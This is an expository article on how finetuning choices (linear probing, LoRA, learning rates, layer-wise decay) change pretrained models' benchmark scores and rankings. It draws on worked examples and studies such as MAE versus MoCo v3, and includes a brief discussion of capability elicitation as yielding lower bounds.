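# How the finetuning protocol changes the measured performance of pretrained models, and what this means for capability elicitation

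## What a finetuning protocol is and what a score measures

A pretrained model is a neural network trained on broad data, such as web text or photographs, before any training on a particular task. To measure how well it does a task, such as telling crops apart in satellite images or solving school mathematics problems, evaluators can test it as it is, which is called direct evaluation. They can also finetune it first, which means training it further on examples of the task, and then test it. Some finetuning is hard to avoid for many image models, because the pretrained network outputs numerical descriptions of images rather than answers to questions.

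The result of finetuning and testing a model is usually one number, such as the percentage of test questions it got right. That number depends on both the model and the training, though readers easily take it for a property of the model alone. The finetuning protocol is the full set of training choices, including which weights to change, how fast to change them, what kind of output layer to use, which data to train on, how long to train, how many trial runs to do first, and how to choose the version whose score is reported. A different protocol can give the same model a different score, and it can change which of two models scores higher.

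### Features, heads and training steps

A neural network computes its output using weights, numbers that training adjusts. A pretrained model set up for classification has two parts. The backbone, which holds nearly all the weights, turns an input into features, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers that describe it. The head, a much smaller output layer, turns the features into an answer. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, write the model as f(x) = v·g(x), where g is the backbone, g(x) the features of the input x, and v the head. This head is linear, which means its output is a weighted sum of the features. To choose between ten classes, the model computes ten such sums and picks the class with the largest.

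A head is specific to a task. *Which Model to Transfer?* (Renggli, Susano Pinto et al., 2020) describes the usual practice of discarding the pretraining head and attaching a new one. Language models are a partial exception. Their output layer already scores every possible next piece of text, so a task whose answers are text needs no new head.

Training goes in steps. At each step the network processes a batch of examples, a loss function puts a number on how wrong its outputs are, and a calculation yields the gradient, which gives for each weight how the loss would change if that weight rose a little. The weights then move a short way in the direction that lowers the loss. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, state the rule in its simplest form:

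new weights = old weights − η × gradient

The factor η is the learning rate. A rate that is too large makes the steps overshoot and training unstable, while one that is too small makes training slow or leaves it stuck at a poor solution. The point at which a rate becomes too large depends on the shape of the loss around the current weights. In classical theory, the best rate is inversely proportional to the sharpest curvature there, which may differ between two pretrained models at the start of finetuning.

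The data for a task come in three parts, which should not overlap. The model is trained on the training set, the validation set is used to choose between options such as learning rates, and the test set gives the final score. Renggli and colleagues used image tasks that each had 800 training examples, 200 validation examples and a full test set. They finetuned each model at two learning rates, kept the version that did better on the validation set, and scored it on the test set. If they had picked the version by its test score, the test set would have become part of the tuning, and the score would have overstated the model's performance.

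### Four ways to adapt a model

The lightest method, a kNN probe (for "k nearest neighbours"), trains no weights. It computes the features of every training example once, then classifies a new input by a vote among the labels of the k training examples whose features lie closest. This works well when the backbone already places inputs of the same class near each other. Even this method involves choices, such as the value of k. *geo-eval-harness* (Lehmann, Robinson and colleagues, 2026), a software framework for comparing models of satellite imagery, uses the five nearest neighbours with equal votes, while Renggli and colleagues use one.

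Linear probing trains only a linear head. The backbone is frozen, meaning that its weights do not change, so the features need to be computed only once and fitting the head takes little compute. In the version that Lehmann and colleagues use, the main remaining choice is how heavily to penalise large weights in the head. They try 40 penalty strengths, choose one on the validation set, and refit the head on the training and validation examples combined. Unlike many other linear probes, theirs has no learning rate to tune. A linear probe can use only information that a weighted sum of the features can extract, so it misses relevant information that the backbone encodes in a more complex way.

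LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, changes what the backbone computes without touching its original weights. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced it for language models too large for convenient retraining. Most of the weights in such a model sit in matrices, each of which multiplies the input x of a layer to give an output. LoRA leaves the pretrained matrix W fixed and adds a trainable correction:

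h = Wx + (α/r)BAx

Here h is the new output, and A and B are two thin matrices. A reduces the input to r numbers, and B expands them back to full size. The rank of the correction, r, is small. For a W of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full retraining would adjust about 16.8 million numbers, while A and B with r = 8 hold 65,536 in total, or about 0.4 per cent as many. B starts at zero, so the correction is also zero and training begins from exactly the pretrained model. The constant α sets the strength of the correction. Hu and colleagues say that with Adam, a common optimizer, tuning α does roughly the same as tuning the learning rate.

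"We used LoRA" is therefore an incomplete description of a protocol. Researchers also have to choose r, α, the learning rate and which matrices receive a correction. Hu and colleagues adapt only the attention layers, which combine information from different positions in a text. Lehmann and colleagues also adapt the layers between the attention layers, and train an output network at the same time.

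Full finetuning starts from the pretrained values and updates all the weights of the backbone, along with the head if there is one, so the features themselves can change to fit the task. It needs the most resources of the four methods, because the change it produces contains as many numbers as the model itself. For GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that Hu and colleagues use as their large example, that is 175 billion. In principle, LoRA approaches full finetuning as the rank grows, if every weight matrix gets a correction.

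### The score as a function of three things

Renggli and colleagues write t(m, D) for the test accuracy of model m after finetuning on dataset D. This notation omits the protocol, which is reasonable as long as the protocol stays the same. When the protocol varies, the notation has to include it, so let S(m, t, p) be the score of model m on task t under protocol p.

Strictly, S is an average over possible training runs and test sets. Two runs of the same protocol can differ because the new head starts from different random weights or the examples arrive in a different order, and a test set is only a sample of possible questions. Renggli and colleagues therefore define their measures with expected values. A published score estimates S from one sample or the mean of a few.

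Many published capability claims specify m and t but give little detail about p. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report on AI models, states that such claims are really about a testing configuration.

With the notation in place, a rank reversal is easy to define. Models m and n show one on task t if there are two protocols p and q such that

S(m, t, p) > S(n, t, p) and S(m, t, q) < S(n, t, q).

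Two invented models, Ash and Birch, show how a finetuning protocol can change a ranking. Under linear probing, Ash scores 82 and Birch 79. After full finetuning, Ash scores 88 and Birch 90. The order flipped because Birch gained 5 points more than Ash, which was enough to overcome Ash's 3-point lead. If a protocol raised every model's score by the same amount, the order would never change, but when models start close together, a small difference in their gains can reverse it. We should therefore look in the evidence for both how much a protocol changes scores and how much that change varies across models.

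### Why the best score found is a lower bound

Suppose an evaluator tries a set P of protocols on one model. The elicited performance is the best result among them:

E(m, t, P) = the maximum of S(m, t, p) over all p in P.

For the invented pair and the two protocols above, the elicited performance is 88 for Ash and 90 for Birch. Trying another protocol can raise this maximum but cannot lower it. Nobody can try every protocol, since the learning rate alone can take infinitely many values. The elicited performance is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do with training of this kind, and Ash could still reach 95 under a protocol that nobody has tried.

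Low scores are harder to interpret for the same reason. A model may fail because no protocol would get it to succeed or because the evaluator's protocols were poor, and the evaluator cannot tell which from the score alone. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capabilities but cannot establish upper bounds with current methods. According to *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), the same limit applies to AI companies' own evaluations, because the results depend on the company's prompts, supporting software and finetuning budget, and an outsider with more computing power or a better set-up may get better results.

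The lower bound holds for true average scores, but noise in the measured scores can break it. Suppose ten protocols all give a model a true accuracy of 70 per cent, and the test set has 400 questions. Each measured score then has a standard error of about 2.3 points. If the ten errors are independent, the highest score will average around 73.5, which is 3.5 points above the true accuracy. Choosing the protocol on the validation set and reporting its score on the test set avoids this bias. Similarly, *Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (2026), a benchmark of training algorithms, never reports the best point along a training run, because that would mean selecting on the same evaluation set. A protocol chosen on validation data may be worse than the true best one, but its expected test score cannot exceed the true maximum, so the lower bound still holds.

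Capability elicitation is trying to get a model to perform a task as well as it can. Finetuning is one way to do this. Others include better prompts, access to tools, and scaffolds, which are programs that call a model repeatedly and direct its work.

Elicitation effort matters most when the capability is dangerous. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) distinguish the capabilities a model exhibits from those it possesses. They warn that a developer who fails to elicit a capability may underestimate the harm a model could do and release it on that basis. In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) raises the same concern about skilled or malicious users, who might unlock abilities that the testers missed. Overestimating a capability causes problems too, such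 as needless delay, but these are easier to undo than the release of a model whose weights anyone can download and keep.

### The same recipe is not always the same chance

The obvious way to compare two models fairly is to fix one protocol and apply it to both, so that neither gets more data, training steps or attention from the researchers. This also makes the comparison easy to repeat.

A shared protocol can still affect models unequally. If one model trains best at a learning rate of 0.001 and another at 0.0001, a shared rate of 0.001 is ideal for the first and may make training unstable for the second. The problem remains even without a learning rate, since a linear probe favours a backbone whose features happen to suit weighted sums over one that holds as much information in a less convenient form. The same difficulty arises in research on optimizers, the algorithms that carry out the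 training steps. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) points out that giving every optimizer identical settings does not guarantee a fair comparison, since the best settings differ between optimizers. Lee and colleagues argue the same for the many variants of LoRA. These works compare training methods, not pretrained models, but the logic carries over because a given setting can also suit one pretrained model better than another.

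Tuning each model separately replaces S(m, t, p) with E(m, t, P), but it can make the comparison unfair, as when a team tries 100 configurations on its own model and five on a rival's. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) notes this danger and describes native tuning as the best result achievable with a comparable search budget, meaning a similar number of configurations tried. Even with equal budgets, the chosen search range may include one model's best setting and miss the other's.

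The right comparison depends on what the score is for. Someone who will only ever use a linear probe needs to know how well models perform with one, even if another protocol would produce better results. Someone who needs to know whether a model could help with a cyberattack needs the best performance that any finetuning protocol can elicit.

### Counting reversals with Kendall's tau

Two protocols applied to a whole collection of models give two rankings, and Kendall's tau (τ) condenses their agreement into one number. Take every possible pair of models. A pair is concordant if both protocols put the same model ahead, and discordant if they disagree, which is exactly a rank reversal. With C concordant pairs, D discordant pairs and N pairs in all,

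τ = (C − D)/N.

Identical rankings give 1, and exactly opposite rankings give −1. For n models, N is n(n − 1)/2.

Tau converts directly into a share of reversed pairs. If no two models tie, every pair is one or the other, so C = N − D. Substituting this gives τ = (N − 2D)/N = 1 − 2D/N, and therefore

D/N = (1 − τ)/2.

*Signal and Noise* (2025), a work on the reliability of language-model benchmarks, derives the complementary formula for the share of pairs that keep their order. *What Is the Optimal Ranking Score Between Precision and Recall?* (2025) describes (1 − τ)/2 as the probability that two scores put a randomly drawn pair in different orders.

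Adding two more invented models to Ash and Birch gives a full example.

| Model | Linear probing | Full finetuning |
|---|---|---|
| Ash | 82 | 88 |
| Birch | 79 | 90 |
| Cedar | 75 | 85 |
| Elm | 70 | 81 |

Four models make six pairs. Ash and Birch change places, and the other five pairs keep their order. So τ = (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67, and the share of reversed pairs is (1 − 0.67)/2, or about 0.17, which is one pair in six. Suppose full finetuning had brought Elm to 89 instead of 81. Elm would then have passed both Cedar and Ash, three of the six pairs would be reversed, and τ would be 0. A τ of 0 thus means that half the pairs are reversed, and even at a τ of 0.8, one pair in ten is.

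Tau doesn't depend on where in the ranking a reversal occurs. It would also be 0.67 if Cedar and Elm had swapped at the bottom of the table and Ash had stayed on top, although that would be a very different outcome for anyone choosing the best model. Tau also counts a reversal between models a tenth of a point apart the same as one between models ten points apart. The simple conversion doesn't hold when there are ties, which are common when papers round their scores, because a tied pair is neither concordant nor discordant. And where many models score almost the same, random variation between runs will reorder some of them, so tau can fall well below 1 even when the two protocols have no systematic difference.

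## Learning rates and learning-rate multipliers

The learning rate is easy to get wrong in finetuning, because a poor rate usually still produces a plausible score. A loss with a single weight is enough to show how finetuning two models at the same rate can favour one of them.

### One rate, two models

Let θ be the distance of a weight from its best value, and suppose that the loss is

L(θ) = ½λθ².

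The constant λ is the curvature. The larger it is, the more steeply the loss rises on either side of its lowest point. The gradient is λθ, so one training step at learning rate η gives

new θ = θ − ηλθ = (1 − ηλ)θ.

Every step therefore multiplies the error by 1 − ηλ. The error shrinks if this factor is between −1 and 1, which for a positive rate means η is below 2/λ. Above that limit, each step overshoots by more than the one before, and training diverges. The best rate is 1/λ, which makes the factor zero, so a single step removes the whole error.

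The table compares two hypothetical pretrained models with the same starting error but different curvatures: 10 for the "flat" model and 100 for the "steep" one. It gives each model's error after ten steps, relative to the starting error.

| Learning rate | Flat model (λ = 10) | Steep model (λ = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 90% | 35% |
| 0.01 | 35% | 0, after one step |
| 0.05 | 0.1% | about 1 million times larger |
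| 0.1 | 0, after one step | about 3.5 billion times larger |

At a rate of 0.01, the steep model reaches its best value in one step, while the flat model still has 35 per cent of its initial error after ten steps. At 0.05, the flat model's error halves with every step, while the steep model's error changes sign and quadruples. An evaluator who uses only 0.01 will therefore conclude that the steep model is better, and one who uses only 0.05 will conclude the opposite, although each model can reach zero error at a suitable rate. Trying both rates on each model and keeping the better result would almost close the gap.

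A real network has millions of weights or more, and its loss is steep in some directions and flat in others. The steepest direction limits the learning rate, so progress along the flat ones is slow. Many protocols also use AdamW, a version of the Adam optimizer, which rescales each weight's step according to the size of its recent gradients. The formula above then holds only loosely, but the learning rate still has a limit, which can differ between models.

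*Fine-tuning MLIP foundation models* (Tompa, Varga-Umbrich and colleagues, 2026) compared seven ways of finetuning models that predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces between them, using five kinds of chemical system and training sets of between 5 and 950,000 examples. Early reports had raised concerns that full finetuning makes these models forget what they learned in pretraining. Tompa and colleagues suspected that much of the trouble came from weaker pretrained models, badly chosen reference energies and unstable training. In their experiments, full finetuning was stable only when they used a lower learning rate than for training from scratch and averaged the weights more heavily over recent steps. They conclude that the quality of the pretrained model, the reference energies and well-chosen training settings often matter more than the choice among the seven methods. That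 conclusion covers all three factors together, so we can't tell from it how much of the effect comes from the learning rate.

### When longer pretraining makes finetuning harder

Two copies of the same network can also need different learning rates if one has had more pretraining. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* with OLMo-1B, an open language model with about a billion weights. They used checkpoints published by the model's developers, which are copies of the model saved at different points during pretraining. The earliest had been trained on 0.04 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) and the latest on about 3 trillion.

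Springer and colleagues finetuned each checkpoint to follow instructions, using a set of 180,000 instructions and responses called Anthropic-HH. They tried seven learning rates per checkpoint, from 0.000001 to 0.0002, and kept the one with the best score on AlpacaEval, a test in which another language model judges whether an answer is better than a reference model's. They repeated the finetuning three times and averaged the results.

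Before instruction tuning, more pretraining always gave a better model. After it, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3 per cent worse on AlpacaEval than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, and 2 per cent worse on ARC, a set of school science questions. It performed about as well as the 1.5-trillion-token checkpoint. The ARC result is a rank reversal, since the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored higher than the 2.3-trillion-token one before tuning and lower after it. Springer and colleagues call this effect catastrophic overtraining.

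The finetuning learning rate was tuned for each checkpoint, so a single badly chosen rate can't explain the result. The coarseness of the search might still explain part of it. Neighbouring rates in the search differed by as much as a factor of five, and the best rate for the longest-trained checkpoint could lie in one of the gaps. The rates were also chosen by AlpacaEval score, and a lower rate might have preserved more of the ARC score while reducing the AlpacaEval score. The effect did not appear in a larger OLMo model with 7 billion weights, trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. The amount of pretraining text is also confounded with the pretraining learning rate, because all the OLMo-1B checkpoints came from one run during which that rate was falling.

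To remove this confound, Springer and colleagues pretrained small models of 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens, letting the learning rate fall to zero in every run. They then finetuned the models on ten datasets at 27 learning rates and measured their perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text or answers better.

At any fixed learning rate, the longer a model had been pretrained, the more finetuning worsened its predictions of ordinary web text. Finetuning moved the weights about the same distance regardless of the amount of pretraining, so the longer-trained models must have been more sensitive to changes of the same size. At high learning rates, longer pretraining eventually led to worse results even on the finetuning task.

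Tuning the learning rate for each model helped in some cases but not all. In the main results, which cover six tasks and a model with 30 million weights, the longest-trained models still got worse on the finetuning task in two cases and on web text in four. The outcome depends on how the best learning rate changes as pretraining continues. If it falls quickly, the smaller steps make up for the model's greater sensitivity. If it falls slowly, the model may keep improving on the new task while losing general ability. If it stays constant, both can get worse. A comparison at one fixed rate would not separate the decline that tuning can remove from the decline that remains.

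A simplified network with two linear layers shows why sensitivity might grow. It learns the strongest patterns in its data first and weaker ones later. Learning a pattern of strength σ lowers the loss by σ². But if random noise with variance γ² then disturbs the weights, having learned that pattern adds about 2dγ²σ to the loss, where d is the width of the network. Suppose that 2dγ² = 0.5. Learning a pattern of strength 2 lowers the loss by 4, and the noise adds back only 1. For a pattern of strength 0.3, the noise adds 0.15, which is more than the 0.09 saved by learning it, so the loss ends up higher than if the network had never learned the pattern. If the noise is large enough, long enough pretraining always reaches such weak patterns. Springer and colleagues prove a similar result for finetuning on a task that differs enough from the pretraining task.

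Curvature explains part of this sensitivity. When a network trains at a fixed learning rate η, its sharpest curvature tends to rise, and under plain gradient descent it reaches 2/η, the stability limit from the one-weight example. Curvature predicted the rise in loss well for small changes to the weights, but the loss rose substantially more than predicted when the changes were as large as those in actual finetuning.

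### Different rates for different parts of a model

So far each model has used one learning rate for all its weights. Suppose one group of weights has a curvature of 10 and another has a curvature of 100. A shared rate must stay below 0.02 for the steep group to converge, and at such rates the flat group loses less than a fifth of its error per step. With a rate of 0.1 for the flat group and 0.01 for the steep one, a single step would eliminate the error in both. Learning-rate multipliers allow such separate rates, because the protocol sets a base rate and each group uses that rate times its own multiplier.

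Practitioners often use learning-rate multipliers to give the head a higher rate than the backbone. Large steps suit a new head, which starts from random weights, but could damage the features the backbone has already learned. If the backbone's multiplier is zero, only the head trains, so head-only training and full finetuning correspond to different values of the same multiplier.

Layer-wise learning-rate decay extends the idea to every layer. If a layer sits k places below the head, its rate is

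rate of layer k = base rate × dᵏ,

where d is a number below 1. The reason for doing this is that early layers tend to hold general features, such as edges in images, that are worth keeping, while later layers need to adapt more to the new task. The idea goes back to ULMFiT, a method for finetuning language models from 2018, and it has since become routine for transformers, the network design behind most language models and many image models.

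The effect of a small difference in d grows quickly with depth. In a 12-layer backbone, d = 0.70 gives the layer nearest the head 70 per cent of the base rate, the sixth layer down 12 per cent and the bottom layer 1.4 per cent. With d = 0.85, the same layers get 85, 38 and 14 per cent. In a 24-layer backbone, d = 0.70 gives the bottom layer 0.02 per cent of the base rate. That layer would hardly change in a short run, even though the protocol counts as full finetuning.

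The simplest multiplier is a single number that scales the learning rate for the whole model. If a hosted finetuning service offers only this setting, the user can't set different rates for the head and the backbone, and knows the actual rate only if the provider discloses the base rate. Two models trained with the same multiplier may have very different rates. For example, a multiplier of 2 gives a rate of 0.0002 for a model with a base rate of 0.0001, but 0.00002 for a model with a base rate of 0.00001. Using the same multiplier could be fairer than using the same rate if the provider tuned each base rate well, but an outside evaluator would have to test this.

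### A multiplier also changes the overall rate

A recipe that works well on photographs may do worse on other images. Graemer and Di Caprio (2026), in *Pretraining and Distillation Matter More Than Architecture Family for Label-Free Single-Cell Classification*, finetuned image models to classify eight types of cultured cell in microscope images. One model, EVA-02, is a vision transformer whose original finetuning recipe uses layer-wise decay with d = 0.70. Graemer and Di Caprio compared this value with a milder decay and a uniform rate, using three training runs for each.

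| Decay factor d | EVA-02 test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (uniform rate) | 91.03% |
| 0.85 | 91.1% |
| 0.70 (original recipe) | 90.51% |

The original decay lowered accuracy by about half a point, with a drop in all three runs (paired t-test, p = 0.032). Two other measures of classification quality fell by 0.5 and 0.7 points, but those drops were not statistically significant, and there were only three runs. The milder decay made almost no difference. Half a point is small, but the models in this study had similar scores. At the uniform rate, EVA-02 was half a point ahead of ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer that scored 90.5 per cent, and the original decay would have eliminated that lead.

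Graemer and Di Caprio suggest that strong decay holds back the early layers, which learned from ordinary photographs and may need to change a good deal for nearly grey images of cells. That is plausible, but the decay also lowered the average learning rate. Over twelve layers of equal size, the multipliers average 0.19 for d = 0.70 and 0.41 for d = 0.85. All the models had a base rate of 0.0001, so at d = 0.70 the backbone trained at an average rate of about 0.00002. Perhaps EVA-02 would have lost the same half point at a uniform rate of 0.00002. The study reports no such run, so its results don't separate the effect of slowing the early layers from the effect of slowing training as a whole.

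Vysyaraju, Duvvuri and colleagues (2026), in *Layerwise Learning-Rate Scaling in Vision Networks*, designed experiments to separate the two. They trained image classifiers from scratch, so there were no pretrained features to protect, and their numbers don't transfer directly to finetuning. Their method does. For each layer-wise schedule they trained up to three comparison models:

- a uniform control, in which every layer has the full base rate;
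- a rate-matched control, in which every layer has the average rate of the schedule;
- a mean-preserving version, which keeps the ratios between layers but scales them so that the average multiplier is 1.

The gap between the first two controls shows the effect of lowering the overall rate, and the gap between the rate-matched control and the original schedule shows the additional effect of treating the layers differently.

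The first experiments compared 38 schedules, none of which raised any layer above the base rate, with uniform controls in 738 short trials. The schedules beat the controls only 18 per cent of the time. Much of the difference followed the average learning rate, and cutting that average to a tenth was associated with a loss of about 15 points of accuracy after one pass through the data. However, an ordinary average understates the harm from very small multipliers. If half the weights train at the full rate and half at a tenth of it, the ordinary average is 0.55, but the formula that best fitted the results gives about 0.40. Schedules that slowed some group of weights to 0.01 of the base rate or less lost roughly another 1.2 points, and multipliers as low as 0.00001 did no further harm. This suggests that such a group is already close to frozen at 0.01.

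Vysyaraju and colleagues then raised the base rate from 0.01 to 0.1 and trained six network designs for ten passes through the data. At the lower base rate, the rate-matched control did worse than the uniform control for all six designs, by 2.9 points on average. At the higher base rate, it did better for four of the six, and the average across all six was 1.8 points higher. The ULMFiT schedule, which they tested unchanged, beat the uniform control for two designs at the lower base rate and five at the higher one. So layer-wise schedules will tend to look harmful when the base rate is too low and helpful when it is too high. In both cases, much of the effect may come from moving the overall rate towards or away from a good value.

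How good a schedule looks also depends on how well the researcher tuned the model it competes with. After 100 passes through the data, one schedule for ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, compared as follows:

| Comparison model | Result of the layer-wise schedule |
|---|---|
| Rate-matched control | 6.4 points better |
| Uniform control at the untuned base rate | 3.4 points better |
| Uniform control after tuning | 2.4 points worse |

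In the first row, treating the layers differently seems to have helped at that average rate. In the last row, a well-tuned uniform rate did better still, though the tuned model also used a different optimizer, which may explain part of the gain. For two other network designs, GoogLeNet and DenseNet, the schedules ended within half a point of the tuned control, inside the 1.53-point margin that Vysyaraju and colleagues had decided in advance to treat as practically equal. On GoogLeNet, treating layers differently gained 0.7 points after ten passes but lost 0.9 after 100.

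To show that layer-wise decay helps one pretrained model and harms another, an evaluator needs to compare it on each model with at least two baselines, a uniform rate with the same average and a tuned uniform rate. Otherwise the result may only mean that the two models work best at different overall learning rates.

### One recipe for sixteen models

In a large benchmark, tuning every model separately may take too much compute, so all the models have to share one set of multipliers. *UltraBench 2* (Radhachandran, Tupper and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 pretrained models on 21 ultrasound-image tasks, training each model once with a frozen backbone and once with full finetuning.

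Their rule for full finetuning combines most of the devices described so far. The head starts at a rate of 0.001, which then falls gradually towards zero over at most 10,000 steps. For the first 1,000 steps the backbone stays frozen, so that the random head can settle. Over the next 1,000 steps the backbone's rate rises from zero towards a cap of 0.01 times the head's current rate. The rule also divides the backbone into four groups, numbered from j = 0 for the earliest layers to j = 3 for the latest, and applies a decay of 0.9:

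backbone rate = head rate × 0.01 × 0.9³⁻ʲ × warm-up,

where the warm-up term goes from 0 to 1 during those second 1,000 steps. With the head at 0.001 and the warm-up complete, the four groups would train at 7.3, 8.1, 9 and 10 millionths. The layer-wise decay is mild, since the earliest group keeps 73 per cent of the latest group's rate. The hundredfold gap between head and backbone matters far more. A multiplier of 0.01 was close to freezing in the experiments of Vysyaraju and colleagues, but the base rate here is the head's, which is high for a pretrained backbone. These backbones clearly did learn, because full finetuning usually gave much better scores than head-only training.

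The two kinds of training can also put models in a different order. In four of the tasks, the model has to outline lumps such as tumours. The score, called Dice, measures how well its outline overlaps with an expert's, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. URFM-L is a model pretrained on about a million ultrasound images. DINOv3 ConvNeXt-L belongs to a general-purpose family pretrained on 1.7 billion images from Instagram. Their average scores were:

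| Model | Head only | Full finetuning |
|---|---|---|
| URFM-L | 0.739 | 0.782 |
| DINOv3 ConvNeXt-L | 0.675 | 0.794 |

The ultrasound model led by 0.064 with a frozen backbone and trailed by 0.012 after full finetuning. Each DINOv3 average has a standard error of 0.008, so the second gap could be due to chance. The two models also had different heads. When Radhachandran and colleagues gave the DINOv3 model the same type of head as URFM-L, it scored 0.594 with a frozen backbone and 0.808 after full finetuning. With matched heads, both gaps are larger, and the reversal is harder to attribute to chance.

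The rest of the ranking also changes. When all 16 models are ranked by their average on these four tasks, 37 of the 120 pairs change order between head-only training and full finetuning (Kendall's tau is about 0.38). Many of those pairs have nearly equal scores, so noise probably accounts for some of the changes. The pattern is clearer among the general-purpose models, where all four DINOv3 models rise under full finetuning and one goes from 14th place to 3rd. Radhachandran and colleagues suspect that this is because ultrasound images look so different from DINOv3's training images. If so, its features would need more adjustment before they became useful, while those of an ultrasound model would fit from the start.

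Some changes of rank in the benchmark don't need this kind of explanation. On the eight disease-diagnosis tasks, URFM-L ranks first after full finetuning and tenth with a frozen backbone. Almost all of that drop comes from one liver-disease task with 11 patients in its test set, where URFM-L scores 0.870 after full finetuning and 0.389 with a frozen backbone. Without that task, URFM-L ranks first under both protocols.

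We can't tell from the benchmark how much of the reordering is due to the learning rate, because full finetuning also used randomly altered copies of the training images and head-only training did not. Radhachandran and colleagues also did not tune the settings for each model, which would have been infeasible at this scale. They capped the learning rate of all 16 backbones at 0.01 times the head's rate. A model that needed a cap of 0.1 times the head's rate would have gained less from full finetuning than it could have, and its place in the ranking would partly reflect the shared cap.

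## Linear probing compared with full finetuning

A model can do well under linear probing and poorly under full finetuning, or the reverse. Linear probing measures how well a weighted sum of the frozen pretrained features can predict the answer, while full finetuning measures how good the pretrained weights are as a starting point for more training.

*Infra-Bench CLS* (Guthrie, Oughton et al., 2026) compares models that recognise airports, power plants and other infrastructure in satellite images, using linear probing to test the quality of their features and full finetuning to test how well they adapt. It also probes a network with random, untrained weights to give a floor for the other probe scores. It uses only probing for AlphaEarth Foundations, because outsiders get just the model's precomputed features.

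### How the two scores come apart

Suppose a backbone outputs two features, a and b, each either +1 or −1, and the correct answer is "yes" when they are equal and "no" when they differ. The features determine the answer completely, but no weighted sum of a and b gets more than three of the four combinations right. If all four are equally common, a linear probe can't score above 75 per cent. Now take a second backbone with a single feature that matches the answer 90 per cent of the time and no other information relevant to the task. The second backbone scores higher under probing, 90 per cent to 75. Under full finetuning, the first can reach 100 per cent, because only its last layer has to learn to combine a and b. The second has to relearn the missing information from the raw input, and with few training examples it may stay near 90 per cent.

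The gap between the two scores is therefore hard to interpret. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) treats it as how much a model still had to learn during finetuning, in a set-up where the "frozen" model also trains its token embeddings. That reading would be misleading for the first backbone above, because pretraining had already supplied all the information, just in a form inconvenient for a linear probe.

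The size of the gap also depends heavily on the task. *GenFT* (2025) reproduces results for a vision transformer on VTAB-1K, a set of 19 image tasks with 1,000 training examples each. Full finetuning averages 65.6 per cent and probing 52.9. On the eight tasks that involve counting, distance, position or orientation, full finetuning averages 47.6 and probing 26.9. On one of these, locating a shape in a simple drawn image, full finetuning scores 57.5 and the probe 12.5. But on a scene-recognition task the probe scores higher, at 51.0 against 38.8. Features learned from ordinary photographs may already suit scene recognition, in which case retraining 86 million weights on 1,000 examples can easily make them worse.

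### Masked autoencoders and MoCo v3

The best-known reversal between the two protocols dates from 2021. That April, *An Empirical Study of Training Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Chen, Xie and He, 2021) introduced MoCo v3, a way of pretraining on photographs without labels. It trains the network to give two crops of the same photograph similar features, and to make those features different from the features of other photographs. MoCo v3 did well at linear probing on ImageNet (more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes), then a popular test for such methods.

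*Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, November 2021) introduced a different method, MAE, which hides 75 per cent of each photograph and trains the network to fill in the missing pixels. An encoder processes the visible patches, and a small decoder reconstructs the rest. After pretraining, the decoder is discarded and the encoder serves as the backbone. The table gives ImageNet accuracy for the two methods at two model sizes, ViT-B (86 million weights) and ViT-L (304 million).

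| Model | Linear probing | Full finetuning |
|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3, ViT-B | 76.7% | 83.2% |
| MAE, ViT-B | 68.0% | 83.6% |
| MoCo v3, ViT-L | 77.6% | 84.1% |
| MAE, ViT-L | 75.8% | 85.9% |

MoCo v3 scores higher in both comparisons under probing and lower in both after full finetuning. BEiT, an older masking method, shows the same reversal more starkly. At ViT-L size, it scored 52.1 per cent in He and colleagues' own probe, 25 points below MoCo v3, but 85.2 per cent after full finetuning, a point above MoCo v3.

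The finetuning half of the reversal is less certain than the linear probing half. At ViT-B size, MAE leads by 0.4 points, and Chen and colleagues often saw differences of 0.1 to 0.3 points when they repeated a run. The 1.8-point lead at ViT-L is more convincing, but it might partly reflect how the head received its input. *A Closer Look at Self-Supervised Lightweight Vision Transformers* (2022) raised a much smaller MoCo v3 model from 73.7 to 76.8 per cent by averaging the features of all patches instead of using MoCo v3's usual single summary feature. If MoCo v3 gained as much at ViT-L, MAE's lead would disappear.

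Results on a different task make it less likely that this explanation is complete. He et al. also finetuned the models to find and outline objects in photographs, searching for the best learning rate, weight decay, training length and one other setting separately for each model. At ViT-L size, MAE scored 53.3 and MoCo v3 scored 49.3, out of a perfect score of 100.

He and colleagues unfroze the last few of ViT-L's 24 blocks, which can show where between the two protocols the order changes. They used an MAE model with shorter pretraining than the one in the table.

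| Trained part of the MAE backbone | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (linear probing) | 73.5% |
| Half of the last block | 79.1% |
| The last block | 81.0% |
| All 24 blocks | 84.9% |

Training a single block closes about two thirds of MAE's gap between linear probing and full finetuning, and MAE outperforms MoCo v3 when one or more blocks are trained. Much of what the probe missed was therefore probably in a form that a weighted sum can't use but one further layer of processing can.

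"Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners" suggests that the last layers of an autoencoder specialise in reconstruction, which is of little use for recognising objects. A deeper decoder can take over that work and leave the encoder's final features more abstract. Increasing the decoder from one block to eight raised linear probing accuracy from 65.5 to 73.5 per cent, but finetuned accuracy only from 84.8 to 84.9 per cent. A researcher comparing these designs would therefore conclude that decoder depth matters a great deal if they used probing, but hardly matters if they used finetuning.

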